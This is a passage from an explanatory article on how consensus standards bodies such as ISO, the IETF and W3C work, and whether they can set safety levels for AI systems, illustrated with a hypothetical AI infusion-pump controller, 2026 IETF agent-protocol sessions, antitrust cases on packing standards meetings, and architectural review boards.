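# Consensus standards bodies and architectural review in the governance of safety-critical AI

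## What are consensus standards, and when is an AI system safety-critical?

A technical standard is a document that sets out common rules for making, testing or running something, meant for repeated use. Screw threads, plug shapes and the format of web pages all follow standards. Standards bodies, many of them private non-profits, bring together people mainly from industry to write these documents. A consensus standard is one that such a body adopts only after the participants reach general agreement. It is voluntary when published, but laws, contracts and courts can make it hard to avoid.

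The two best-known global standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) dates their joint work on AI to 2017, before most countries had a national AI strategy. Standards now extend to AI in cars, aircraft and hospitals, where its failure can injure or kill people.

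The formal definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary of standardisation that ISO/IEC (2004) published and later confirmed. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, gives that definition. To count as a standard, a document must rest on consensus, have the approval of a recognised body, and contain "rules, guidelines or characteristics" that people can use repeatedly. A company's internal rulebook doesn't meet this definition, however good it is, because nobody outside the company agreed to it.

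### Four kinds of standard

An interface standard specifies how components exchange data or commands, but not how each component works internally. Electropedia's *interface standard* (2013) describes it as concerning the compatibility of components "at their points of interconnection". For example, HTTP, the standard for messages between web browsers and web servers, lets one company's browser fetch a page from another company's server without either company needing to see the other's code.

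Electropedia's *product standard* (2013) defines a product standard as one that specifies the requirements a product must meet to be fit for its purpose. Engineers often call it a performance standard when it specifies results and leaves the design to the manufacturer. IEC 60601-2-24 is a product standard for the basic safety and essential performance of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. CENELEC's *EN 60601-2-24:2015* (2015) is its European edition.

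Test-method standards specify how to measure something. Electropedia's definition of a *testing standard* (2013) includes sampling, statistical methods and the order of the tests. Test methods can be very detailed. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the US federal standard for child car seats, a product standard that contains test methods and is more than 18,000 words long. It specifies the temperature at which a laboratory must wash the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). With this much detail, two laboratories testing the same seat should get the same result. A test method alone doesn't include a pass mark, so someone still has to choose one.

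A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's procedures, not its products. The main example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001. Two firms can both meet it and sell products of very different quality. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who said that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that adoption of international AI standards was otherwise low.

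Roberts and Ziosi also explain why some standards spread by themselves and others do not. Companies adopt interface standards with little prompting because each gains when its product connects to the rest, much as railways gain from a single gauge. Most safety standards instead limit harm to outsiders. The firm that follows one pays for it, but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, so adoption usually needs pressure from law, reputation or large buyers.

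### Who writes them

Standards bodies have very different membership rules, which determine who can participate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains HTTP and many other internet standards, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and everyone participates as an individual, even if their employer pays them to do so.

ISO's members are 173 national standards bodies, one for each country. Individuals and companies cannot join, so an engineer who wants to shape an ISO standard goes through a national body first. Only full members have complete voting rights; the two other membership categories give less influence. The IEC also works through national committees, as do CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. National bodies nominate the people on the European technical committees, and the European rules bind members more tightly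 than those of ISO and the IEC. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*, each national body must adopt every finished European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard, so one text applies in 34 countries.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, has companies and other organisations as its members. It has no individual membership, though a working group can bring in an outsider as an "invited expert". Fees depend on the member's type, revenue and location. From April 2026, a small Indian company would pay $1,905 a year and a large French one €59,500, according to W3C's *Membership Fees*.

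Projects under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for shared software, also depend on member organisations. One of them, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts open standards for AI agents, counted 247 member organisations in August 2026. Payment secures a more definite place in governance there than at the W3C. According to *Members*, the foundation's list of membership tiers, the Platinum tier costs $350,000 and guarantees each of its eight members a seat on the governing board. The foundation listed that tier as unavailable to new members.

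Some groups may be absent from standards bodies that are formally open to them, such as a patients' group that cannot afford to take part. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that many bodies charge membership fees, keep drafts out of public view and sell finished standards for hundreds of pounds, and that most people with the right technical knowledge already work in industry.

### What counts as consensus

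Consensus in standards work requires more than a bare majority, but it "need not imply unanimity", according to a note in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013). The entry gives the Guide 2 definition, which is "general agreement" that meets two conditions. No "important part of the concerned interests" may keep up "sustained opposition to substantial issues", and the process must involve "seeking to take into account the views of all parties concerned" and trying to reconcile conflicting arguments.

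Suppose a committee is setting a minimum volume for a pump's alarm. If one manufacturer objects but drops the matter after hearing the reasons, the committee still has consensus. If organisations of hospital nurses objected to every draft, arguing that staff could not hear the alarm, the chair would find it much harder to declare consensus. Deciding what counts as "sustained", "substantial" or "important" takes judgement, and the definition includes no formula for it, so standards bodies use their own procedures, only some of which include formal votes.

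The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a separate interest in the matter. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, so it needed some account of a proper international standard. The committee that oversees the agreement settled on six principles in November 2000, which appear in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017):

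1. Transparency: a body should publish its plans early, give interested parties time to comment in writing and take the comments into account.
2. Openness: relevant bodies from all WTO members should be able to join and take part at every stage, without discrimination.
3. Impartiality and consensus: the process should not favour a particular supplier, country or region.
4. Effectiveness and relevance: standards should meet regulatory and market needs, keep up with science and, where possible, fix performance and leave design free.
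5. Coherence: international bodies should avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
6. Development dimension: bodies should look for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

These six principles are mostly rules for fair procedure, meant to support trade. They address safety only indirectly, through the "regulatory and market needs" in the fourth principle. A committee could follow all six and still set the wrong safety limit.

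### How a voluntary document becomes binding

CEN and CENELEC describe European Standards as voluntary, but they stop being voluntary when someone with power over the maker insists on one. For example, if a hospital's order for pumps names IEC 60601-2-24, a supplier that ignores the standard breaks the contract. A government that buys only compliant products can change a whole market without passing a law, and large private buyers have similar leverage over their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because the same model serves customers in many sectors and no single buyer dominates.

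Regulation gives a standard more force. A legislature can write the rules itself and call them a standard, as with the US child-seat rules, or it can refer to a document that a private body wrote. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration often refers to standards of the American National Standards Institute. In the EU, companies that follow designated European standards get a presumption of conformity with certain laws, meaning that authorities treat them as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Companies may meet those laws by other means, but many will prefer following the standard to arguing their own case. Governments also benefit, because they can draw on the knowledge of engineers they don't employ.

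Trade law pushes in the same direction, but the WTO agreement lets a government depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Roberts and Ziosi note that national rules diverge as a result.

Courts can also give weight to a standard that no law mentions. A judge deciding whether a company behaved reasonably can compare its conduct with a published standard, so following the standard may help the company and ignoring it may hurt. The Ada Lovelace Institute cautions, using medicine as an example, that compliance does not necessarily clear a defendant. It notes that courts in malpractice trials call expert witnesses to help establish what reasonable care would have been.

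### When an AI system is safety-critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage to property or the environment. Whether an AI system is safety-critical depends more on how it is used than on its technology. For example, a language model would be safety-critical if it set drug doses at a hospital, but not if it drafted the hospital's newsletter.

The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the general standard for safety in electronic control systems, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health. No machine is free from all risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable, and they cannot do so by measurement alone.

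Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to its inputs and to its own faults. Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013) describes it in terms of units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". *What Is Functional Safety?*, from the electronics maker Omron, gives the example of an electric motor that can overheat. A sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety because it detects a condition and reacts to it. Thicker insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it detects nothing. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* includes hardware, software and people in the system where the safety function needs them.

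Infusion pumps are an example of ordinary equipment that is safety-critical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps from 2005 through 2009, including many injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same years, according to FDA's *Infusion Pumps*. These figures are old, and a report does not prove that the pump caused the harm. The causes listed in FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Clinical and Biomedical Engineers* are still instructive because they vary so much: software defects, confusing user interfaces, and problems with mechanical parts and batteries. Many pumps already have protective functions. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes alarms for air or a blockage in the tubing, and "smart" pumps that warn a nurse who enters a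 setting outside specified limits.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The maker can do this itself and sign a declaration that the requirements are met. The WTO committee observes that a system relying on such declarations often depends on inspections of products on the market, serious penalties for false declarations and workable liability law. In certification, a third party does the checking and states in writing that the requirements are met. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. For example, a laboratory might test the pump, a certifier might issue a certificate for it, and an accreditation body would vouch for the certifier.

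Engineers call the whole argument for a system's safety a safety case. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The FDA brought this idea into its guidance for pump makers under the name "assurance case", as in the title of FDA's *Assurance Case Report*.

### An AI controller on an infusion pump

Suppose a hospital adds an AI controller to a pump that delivers a drug for raising blood pressure. The controller repeatedly reads the patient's monitor, calculates a new rate and sends it to the pump, while a nurse checks in occasionally. If the patient gets too little of the drug, their organs may not get enough blood, and too much can do serious harm. Each kind of standard covers part of this arrangement.

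| Part of the arrangement | Kind of standard | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between monitor, controller and pump | Interface | Format, units and timing of a command | Whether the commanded rate suits the patient |
| The pump | Product (IEC 60601-2-24) | Basic safety and essential performance of the pump | Whether the controller chose well |
| Laboratory checks on delivery | Test method | How to measure the error in the flow | How much error is tolerable |
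| The company that builds the controller | Management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | Procedures for managing its AI work | Whether this controller is safe |

A system can satisfy every standard in the table and still give a patient a dangerous dose. For example, if a sensor slips and the monitor reports a blood pressure far below the true one, the controller raises the infusion rate. Its command is correctly formatted, the pump delivers exactly what the command specified, and the developer's procedures are all in order.

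Functional safety offers a partial answer. An engineer can add a simple, separate device that caps the rate, or that stops the controller and calls the nurse when a reading jumps implausibly. This catches gross errors but misses a rate that is within the permitted range and wrong for the particular patient. The reason to use an AI controller is to choose a good rate within that range.

A committee could try to close the gap with a product standard for the controller. The standard would have to state how often and how badly the controller may err, and for which patients, and the committee would have to find a way to test this. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts this sort of problem with the child's car seat, whose measures, tests and remedies are well understood. For AI, it asks how thoroughly to test a system and which situations to put first, and it finds the technical part of such questions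 hard to separate from the value judgement. For example, a tighter limit on overdoses might mean more patients get too little of the drug. Engineers can estimate that trade-off, but their expertise gives them no special authority to choose between the two groups of patients.

Governments are nevertheless turning to standards bodies to decide how safe an AI system must be. It is unclear whether a process that people built largely to make products work together can also make that decision.

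## How do open bodies reach consensus, and who can dominate them?

To settle disagreements, the IETF avoids formal votes and asks whether anyone still has a good objection, while ISO counts the votes of countries. Both procedures let outsiders object, but a company that wants a particular result can also exploit them.

### An internet standard, from draft to appeal

Suppose an engineer wants a standard way for hospital software to send a stop command to an AI controller. She writes up her idea as an Internet-Draft and posts it on the IETF's website. Anyone can do this, and the draft has no official standing. It expires after about six months unless she updates it.

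If no working group covers the subject, she and her supporters can ask for a "birds of a feather" session (BoF), which tests whether enough people want to work on the problem. A new group also needs a charter setting out what it will and won't do. An area director, one of about fifteen people on the Internet Engineering Steering Group, has to take the charter forward. Until one does, the IETF's tracking system lists the charter as not under consideration. The steering group reviews the charter with the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks at the internet's overall design, and normally asks for public comments before deciding. The IETF's *WG Review* (2026) invited comments until 23 February on a proposed group called Authenticated Transfer.

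Once a group exists, it can adopt her draft, and from then on the group controls the text. Participants argue about it on a mailing list and at meetings. When the chair thinks they have finished, a working-group last call gives them a final chance to object. The area director then reviews the document, the whole IETF gets at least two weeks to comment, and the steering group ballots on it. Any of its members who sees a serious problem can enter a "Discuss", which normally holds up the document until the problem is resolved.

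Someone who thinks a chair ignored an objection can appeal to the chair, then to the area director, the steering group and finally the Architecture Board. RFC 2026, the IETF's basic rulebook from 1996, allows two months for each step.

### Rough consensus

The IETF calls its standard of agreement "rough consensus". Under RFC 2418, its 1998 rules for working groups, 51% support is too little and 99% is more than enough, and the chair judges whether a group has reached rough consensus. Pete Resnick, a longtime participant, explained the idea more fully in RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), which is not binding but is the usual reference.

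Resnick wants chairs to look for objections instead of counting supporters. Asking who cannot live with design A, and why, is more useful than asking who prefers it, which shows only how popular it is. Some people will answer that they would have done it differently, which is no reason to reject the design. Others may say that the stop command will get lost when the network is busy. The group then has to address that problem, either by changing the design or by explaining why the risk is acceptable, even if the explanation doesn't satisfy the person who objected.

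So a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. Resnick also argues that five in favour and a hundred against might be enough. For example, if a company sends a hundred employees to oppose the stop command and they repeat an objection that the group has already answered, the chair can go ahead without them. IETF groups take shows of hands, and used to hum, but only to find out where people disagree.

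This makes the chair powerful, because the chair decides whether an answer was good enough. Area directors appoint the chairs, and a nominating committee picks the area directors. The IETF draws that committee's ten voting members at random from volunteers with a record of recent participation, and no more than two may have the same employer. A company would find it hard to pack the committee, though it can still employ many of the people qualified to chair a group.

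### How ISO counts votes

At ISO, the engineer would have to persuade her national standards body or another eligible proposer to submit the idea. The *ISO/IEC Directives* set out the stages:

1. Proposal: two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must support the project, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts to it.
2. Preparation: those experts write a working draft.
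3. Committee: national bodies comment on the draft until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus.
4. Enquiry: all of ISO's national members may vote, over 12 weeks.
5. Approval: a final draft goes to an eight-week vote. ISO can skip this if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
6. Publication.

Participating members are the countries that have undertaken to work and vote in that committee. At the enquiry and approval stages, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour of a draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Abstentions don't count.

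Suppose 30 countries vote, all of them participating members, with 21 in favour and 9 against. Support is 70%, which is more than two-thirds. But opposition is 30%, which is more than a quarter, so the draft fails.

The supporters can reverse this result without converting anyone. If two of the nine opponents abstain, the count is 21 to 7, so opposition is exactly a quarter and the draft passes. ISO also disregards negative votes without technical reasons, so the draft would also pass if two of the nine opponents gave none.

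When only participating members vote, the limit on opposition is always the harder test, because it requires 75% support. The two-thirds rule matters when other countries vote too, because it stops them from passing a draft without enough support from the countries that worked on it. Suppose 18 participating members split 11 to 7, and 12 other countries all vote yes. Opposition is 7 out of 30, which is within the limit, but support among the participating members is only 61%, so the draft fails.

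A well-known case is Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. In September 2007 it failed both tests, with 53% of participating members in favour and 26% of all votes against. National bodies then met to work through the comments, and many countries changed their votes. By the end of March 2008 support had risen to 75% and opposition had fallen to 14%. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals.

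ISO committees, like IETF groups, have to consider technical comments. But a country with an excellent objection can still lose in the end if too few other countries support it.

### Agent protocols: 154 to 51, and no charter

In July 2026 the IETF held a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session on how AI agents should communicate with each other and with software tools. Companies had already produced several competing protocols. RIPE Labs (2026) lists four, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A). Supporters of an IETF effort had held a side meeting in Montreal and a coordination meeting in Shenzhen. Krishnan submitted the request for the July session, *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), in May and got approval on 11 June.

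The session took place in Vienna on 23 July under the name "agentproto". The draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record eight shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
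| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three-quarters of those with an opinion wanted a group, but about the same share thought the proposed scope was wrong. They disagreed about what was wrong with it. Brian Trammell wanted a smaller scope, focused on the few basic functions that agents need and existing protocols lack. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the planned overall framework, and worried that nobody had shown how to pass complicated permissions between agents safely. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, pointed out that people might have voted no because the scope was incomplete rather than mistaken.

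The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) slides proposed a charter that excluded standards for how agents make decisions and for "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing hallucinations. Altanai Bisht didn't expect a protocol to prevent deepfakes, but argued that it should at least carry audit signals so that applications could detect misuse. Suresh Krishnan, another proponent, replied to a related question that rules about what an agent is authorised to do belonged in OAuth, a separate IETF effort on delegated access.

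The line between communication and behaviour is reasonable for network engineers, and the draft did allow for user confirmation through the protocol. In a hospital, a nurse could be asked to approve a large change in the infusion rate. But the group would not have decided which changes were large enough to need approval, or whether the agent had chosen a good rate. Under the charter, people would be able to audit an agent's actions, but an agent's credentials expire, and Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether the group would also identify a lasting owner responsible for those actions.

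According to the minutes, the counts were not binding, and only the steering group can approve a charter. The chairs planned to confirm the results on a mailing list and reopen the question of scope there. Some press reports were wrong about this. *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the group "was chartered with strong consensus". By October, the IETF had approved a different group's charter, which lists agentproto among the working groups to coordinate with. This suggests the effort was still under way, but it doesn't show that agentproto had its own charter.

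### DAWN: agreement on a narrower problem

That other group is Discovery of Agents With Names, or DAWN, which deals with how software finds an agent before any conversation starts. Its BoF, two days before the agentproto session, went less smoothly. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, Jonathan Rosenberg called internet-wide discovery unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to a single organisation. Usama Sardar objected to leaving out trust, since some discovered agents might be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the area director in charge, insisted on a narrow scope and ended the session unsure whether a group would result. Hayes wrote that DAWN had been deferred and called agentproto "the only decisive path forward".

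DAWN nevertheless got its charter. The text went into internal review in late August, and the IETF ballot of 31 August shows how one objection can hold up a draft there. Three members of the steering group supported the draft and three had no objection, which was enough for it to pass. But Roman Danyliw had entered a "Block", which kept it from public review until someone resolved his objection.

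Danyliw questioned two passages in the draft charter for IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026, last updated on 22 October), and both had changed by the time the steering group approved it. Danyliw asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the internet. The approved charter covers local networks, single organisations, and "cooperating parties with trust relationships" on the public internet. The draft also said only that the group would "consider" protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the information, and Danyliw asked whether the group could therefore ignore them. The revised sentence commits the group to protecting integrity, so that nobody can alter the information unnoticed, but no longer mentions confidentiality.

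A DAWN protocol will give a client basic public facts about an agent, such as its type, how to reach it and which protocol it uses. Hospital software could use it to find a dosing agent on the local network. The charter excludes managing agents' identities, as well as any evaluation of trust beyond the secure exchange of this information. Charles Eckel, the area director for agentproto, welcomed those exclusions in the August ballot because they kept DAWN focused, and noted that another group was already taking up agent identity.

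Consensus worked well in DAWN. People raised specific objections, and the text improved. But DAWN reached consensus partly by setting aside the hardest questions. That is often good engineering, because a protocol for finding agents is useful without a theory of which agents deserve trust. It becomes a problem if every group does the same and a hospital assumes that one of them has dealt with safety.

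### Packing the meeting: Allied Tube

One of the best-known examples of packing a standards meeting in the United States involves plastic conduit, tubing that holds electrical wires inside a building. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law with little or no change. In 1980 the code did not approve plastic conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed an amendment to allow it, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The amendment then needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

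Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, organised the opposition with other steel companies. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting. Allied alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The amendment lost by 394 votes to 390.

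Indian Head appealed within the association, which found that the steel companies had got around its rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued Allied under antitrust law, and a jury awarded $3.8 million before the tripling the law requires. US antitrust law generally protects people who lobby the government, even when they want to hurt a competitor. Allied claimed this immunity, arguing that influencing a code that governments adopt is a form of lobbying.

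The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The association was a private body, and many of its members had a financial interest in the outcome. The Court held that a company with such an interest has no lobbying immunity when it uses decision-making power in a private body and the resulting standard harms a competitor in the market by its own force. Allied was therefore free to argue against plastic conduit but not to stack the vote.

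The IETF's approach would have given the recruits less power. None of them spoke at the meeting to explain why they opposed the amendment, so a chair following Resnick could have discounted their opposition. ISO's rule of one vote per country also stops a company from flying in 155 voters, but the company can try to influence the national bodies instead. Before the 2007 vote on Office Open XML, Microsoft business partners joined the Swedish committee at the last minute and helped turn the committee in favour of the standard. A Microsoft employee had offered partners incentives to take part, which the company called a mistake. Sweden's standards institute threw out the result because one company had voted more than once.

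### A friendly interpretation: Hydrolevel

A company can sway a standards body with just two well-placed people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers. In the early 1970s, the code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, since a boiler that keeps heating without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a smaller company, introduced one with a time delay and won over an important customer.

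John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. In 1971 James and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, who drafted the reply. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that a time delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

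Hydrolevel protested, and ASME sent another letter in 1972, but James had helped write part of that too. Hydrolevel sued in 1975 and eventually went out of business. McDonnell & Miller and Hardin's employer settled. ASME fought the case, arguing that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against ASME, holding that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations its agents commit with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably believe they speak for the body. The body is liable even if the agents are unpaid volunteers, and even if it doesn't benefit. The Court reasoned that ASME was well placed to prevent its agents from abusing their position, and that liability would give it a reason to do so. In 2004 Congress reduced the liability of standards bodies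 that notify the government of their work, mainly by limiting what they owe to actual instead of triple damages. That protection does not extend to the companies taking part.

The case matters for any standard that is hard to read, because later interpretations supply much of its practical meaning. For example, a committee might require an AI controller to respond to a sensor fault "without undue delay". Whoever answers the first letter asking what that phrase means could decide which products stay on the market.

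Antitrust law is also a limited remedy. Indian Head and Hydrolevel could sue because they had lost business. If every pump manufacturer wanted the same weak alarm requirement, there might be no excluded rival to sue, and the people at risk would be patients unaware of the committee.

### Who can afford to take part

Most influence on standards is legal and comes from having people who can read drafts, answer emails and attend meetings for years. Following the IETF's agent work in person meant travelling to Montreal, Shenzhen and Vienna within nine months. Remote participants avoid the travel but still need to put in the hours. At ISO, a participant may need to work through a national committee as well as the international one, and W3C also charges membership fees.

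The agentproto slides are a small example of who does the work. Eight people presented the case for the group: three from Huawei, two from Cisco and one each from Alibaba, China Mobile and Nokia. Two of them also volunteered to take the notes. One example in the presentation was a medical triage agent, but none of the presenters represented a hospital or a patients' group. Five companies therefore had a large part in framing the question that participants then discussed. This was not improper, since somebody has to propose the work and few people want to take notes.

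Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) measured the effects of commercial participation over a longer period, using IETF proposals from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became a big business and the IETF's output slowed. As more commercial participants got involved, proposals for standards took longer to reach agreement relative to documents that set no standard. Simcoe attributes this to companies fighting over details because they had more to gain or lose from them. This is evidence of conflict between companies, not capture by one of them. Rivals who check each other can improve a standard, but they are less likely to check each other over a cost they all want to avoid.

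Governments can dominate a committee too. According to leaked memos reported by the *New York Times* in 2013, the US National Security Agency pushed a method for generating random numbers into an ISO standard and eventually became the standard's only editor. Cryptographers had warned in 2007 that the method could contain a back door. The agency did not need to pack a vote, because few other people had the expertise or patience to challenge the text.

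AI may now make it easier to flood an open process. Mark Nottingham, a veteran author of web standards, gave a talk about this at the Vienna meeting. He reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation* that groups are receiving large numbers of AI-generated drafts and long AI-assisted messages, and that some participants appear to be bots. The same tools help people who are short of time or don't write English well. But the effort of writing a serious draft used to keep out people who weren't committed, and Nottingham warned that the IETF's openness "may be a vulnerability".

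Rough consensus handles a hundred people who vote without giving reasons better than a hundred plausible objections, because a chair can ignore a show of hands but must read an argument before deciding that the group has already answered it. Someone who only wants to delay a standard could therefore use a language model to generate objections. Nottingham raised the possibility of disclosure rules, and of giving drafts less weight until a group has agreed on what it needs, but was unsure that disclosure could be enforced. AI is also being used to prepare the record of meetings, as when a co-chair compiled the draft agentproto minutes with Claude from human notes, chat logs and slides, and asked participants to correct them.

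### The case for letting implementers lead

The usual reply is that companies dominate standards bodies because they know the most. An engineer who has built a pump knows how fast its motor can stop, and a standard written without such people might be impossible to follow. IETF participants made this argument in Vienna, where Ted Hardie told the DAWN session to start with what companies had already published and people were using, and Dan Druta wanted the requirements to come from those who had already built such systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's observation that most of the relevant technical experts work in industry supports the argument, since excluding them would make a committee more independent but less knowledgeable.

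This is a strong argument for interface standards, where a bad design usually fails in ways that its makers notice. Even there, it supports only the people who will implement the standard, not everyone who works in the industry. At the agentproto session, 137 people offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A, which already had working systems, would move to a new IETF design. But someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which Dapeng Liu took as a sign that they would cooperate.

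The argument is weaker when a standard has to set an acceptable level of harm. Manufacturers can say what a louder alarm or a more accurate sensor would cost. Nurses know whether anyone will hear the alarm at night, and patients bear the risk if nobody does. The committee needs the expertise of nurses and patients too, but they are much less likely to have an employer who will send them to meetings abroad.

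## What can an architectural review committee do?

A committee that included nurses and patients would still work on one standard at a time. Hospital software follows dozens of standards, and some failures appear only when several are used together.

Suppose an AI agent sends an infusion pump an order to give a patient one extra dose of a drug. The order passes through a network server that closes any connection after 30 seconds of silence, to clear out dead ones. The pump's software takes 40 seconds to check the order against the patient's record, so the connection closes before the check is finished. The agent treats the order as failed and sends it again, because the network is unreliable. The pump receives two valid orders and gives two doses, even though the timeout and the retry are both sensible and each piece of software followed its specification.

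In *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, Park and Siddique (2026) propose that an agent that loses a connection must be able to find out whether the first task is still running "before blindly repeating a consequential request". The document, which is only an Internet-Draft, also warns that the separate groups drafting specifications for how agents find each other, log in and communicate could each end up with their own definition of an agent's identity or of delegated authority. Park and Siddique want the IETF to coordinate this work across all its groups.

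An architectural review committee is a small group that checks whether separate specifications fit together and follow shared design principles. The Internet Architecture Board and W3C's Technical Architecture Group do this mostly by giving advice. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can also block a change to their specification.

### The Internet Architecture Board

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) has thirteen full members: the chair of the IETF and twelve others, who serve two-year terms. The IETF's nominating committee chooses them, and they serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Under Carpenter's *Charter of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB)* (2000), the board reviews the proposed charter of each new working group for "architectural consistency and integrity" and gives the steering group feedback. It also runs workshops on difficult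 design questions, and should notice long-term problems and alert the groups that can fix them.

The IAB has no general power to reject a standard because it conflicts with another one. Its firmer powers are to refuse candidates for the steering group and to hear appeals from people who think the standards process went wrong. It can act only if at least seven members are in favour and no more than two are against, so any three members can block a decision. The charter also gave the IAB a say over who publishes the IETF's documents, but since 2022 that document series has had its own governance.

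Brian Carpenter, who edited the charter and chaired the board from 1995 to 2000, assessed the charter nearly two decades later in *Commentary on the IAB Charter* (2019). Carpenter thought the reviews of new groups and the handling of appeals worked as intended. The steering group had received about 38 appeals since 2002, and 14 of them had gone on to the IAB. But Carpenter had "no clear idea" whether the board had achieved any of its long-range goals. The charter's sentence giving the board oversight of the standards process seemed to Carpenter "to mean nothing" in practice.

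The IAB used to have more power. In the early 1990s the internet was running out of addresses, because the Internet Protocol (IP) allowed only about four billion. IETF participants were still analysing the problem when the IAB met in Kobe, Japan, in June 1992. After the meeting the board proposed replacing IP with a new version based on CLNP, a protocol from ISO's family of network standards. Many participants felt that the board had overstepped. By the end of the year the board was no longer in charge of the IETF, and the steering group had taken over the power to approve internet standards. The same reforms created the independent nominating committee. The IETF later settled on a different replacement, IPv6.

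Participants objected to the IAB's choice of CLNP because a small committee had tried to settle a question that they were still working on. The IAB needed them to write the specifications and build the software, so it could not impose a design on them. The dispute doesn't prove that CLNP was the wrong choice. More than thirty years later, IPv6 still hasn't fully replaced IPv4, and nobody can know whether CLNP would have spread faster.

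### W3C and First-Party Sets

The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) does a similar job for the web. W3C lists eight elected members (one of whom has resigned), three appointed members, and Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, who is a member for life. W3C's member organisations vote in the elections, and its staff choose the appointed members. According to a W3C announcement, the TAG itself and the Advisory Board, another elected committee, ratified two earlier appointments. Competition for seats can be weak. Four people stood for the four places with terms starting in February 2026, so W3C declared them all elected.

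W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) writes down principles of web architecture and gives advisory design reviews to people designing new web features who ask for them. Its members have a more formal role on the councils that handle formal objections at W3C, according to a W3C guide for TAG members. But a browser company doesn't need W3C's permission to add a feature to its own browser.

Google's First-Party Sets proposal tested how much a critical review could achieve. Google was planning to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser. Cookies are small pieces of data that websites store in a visitor's browser, and third-party cookies belong to a site other than the one the person is visiting. Advertisers use them to track people across the web. First-Party Sets would let a company declare that several of its websites belonged together, so that the browser could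 treat them as a single site for some purposes.

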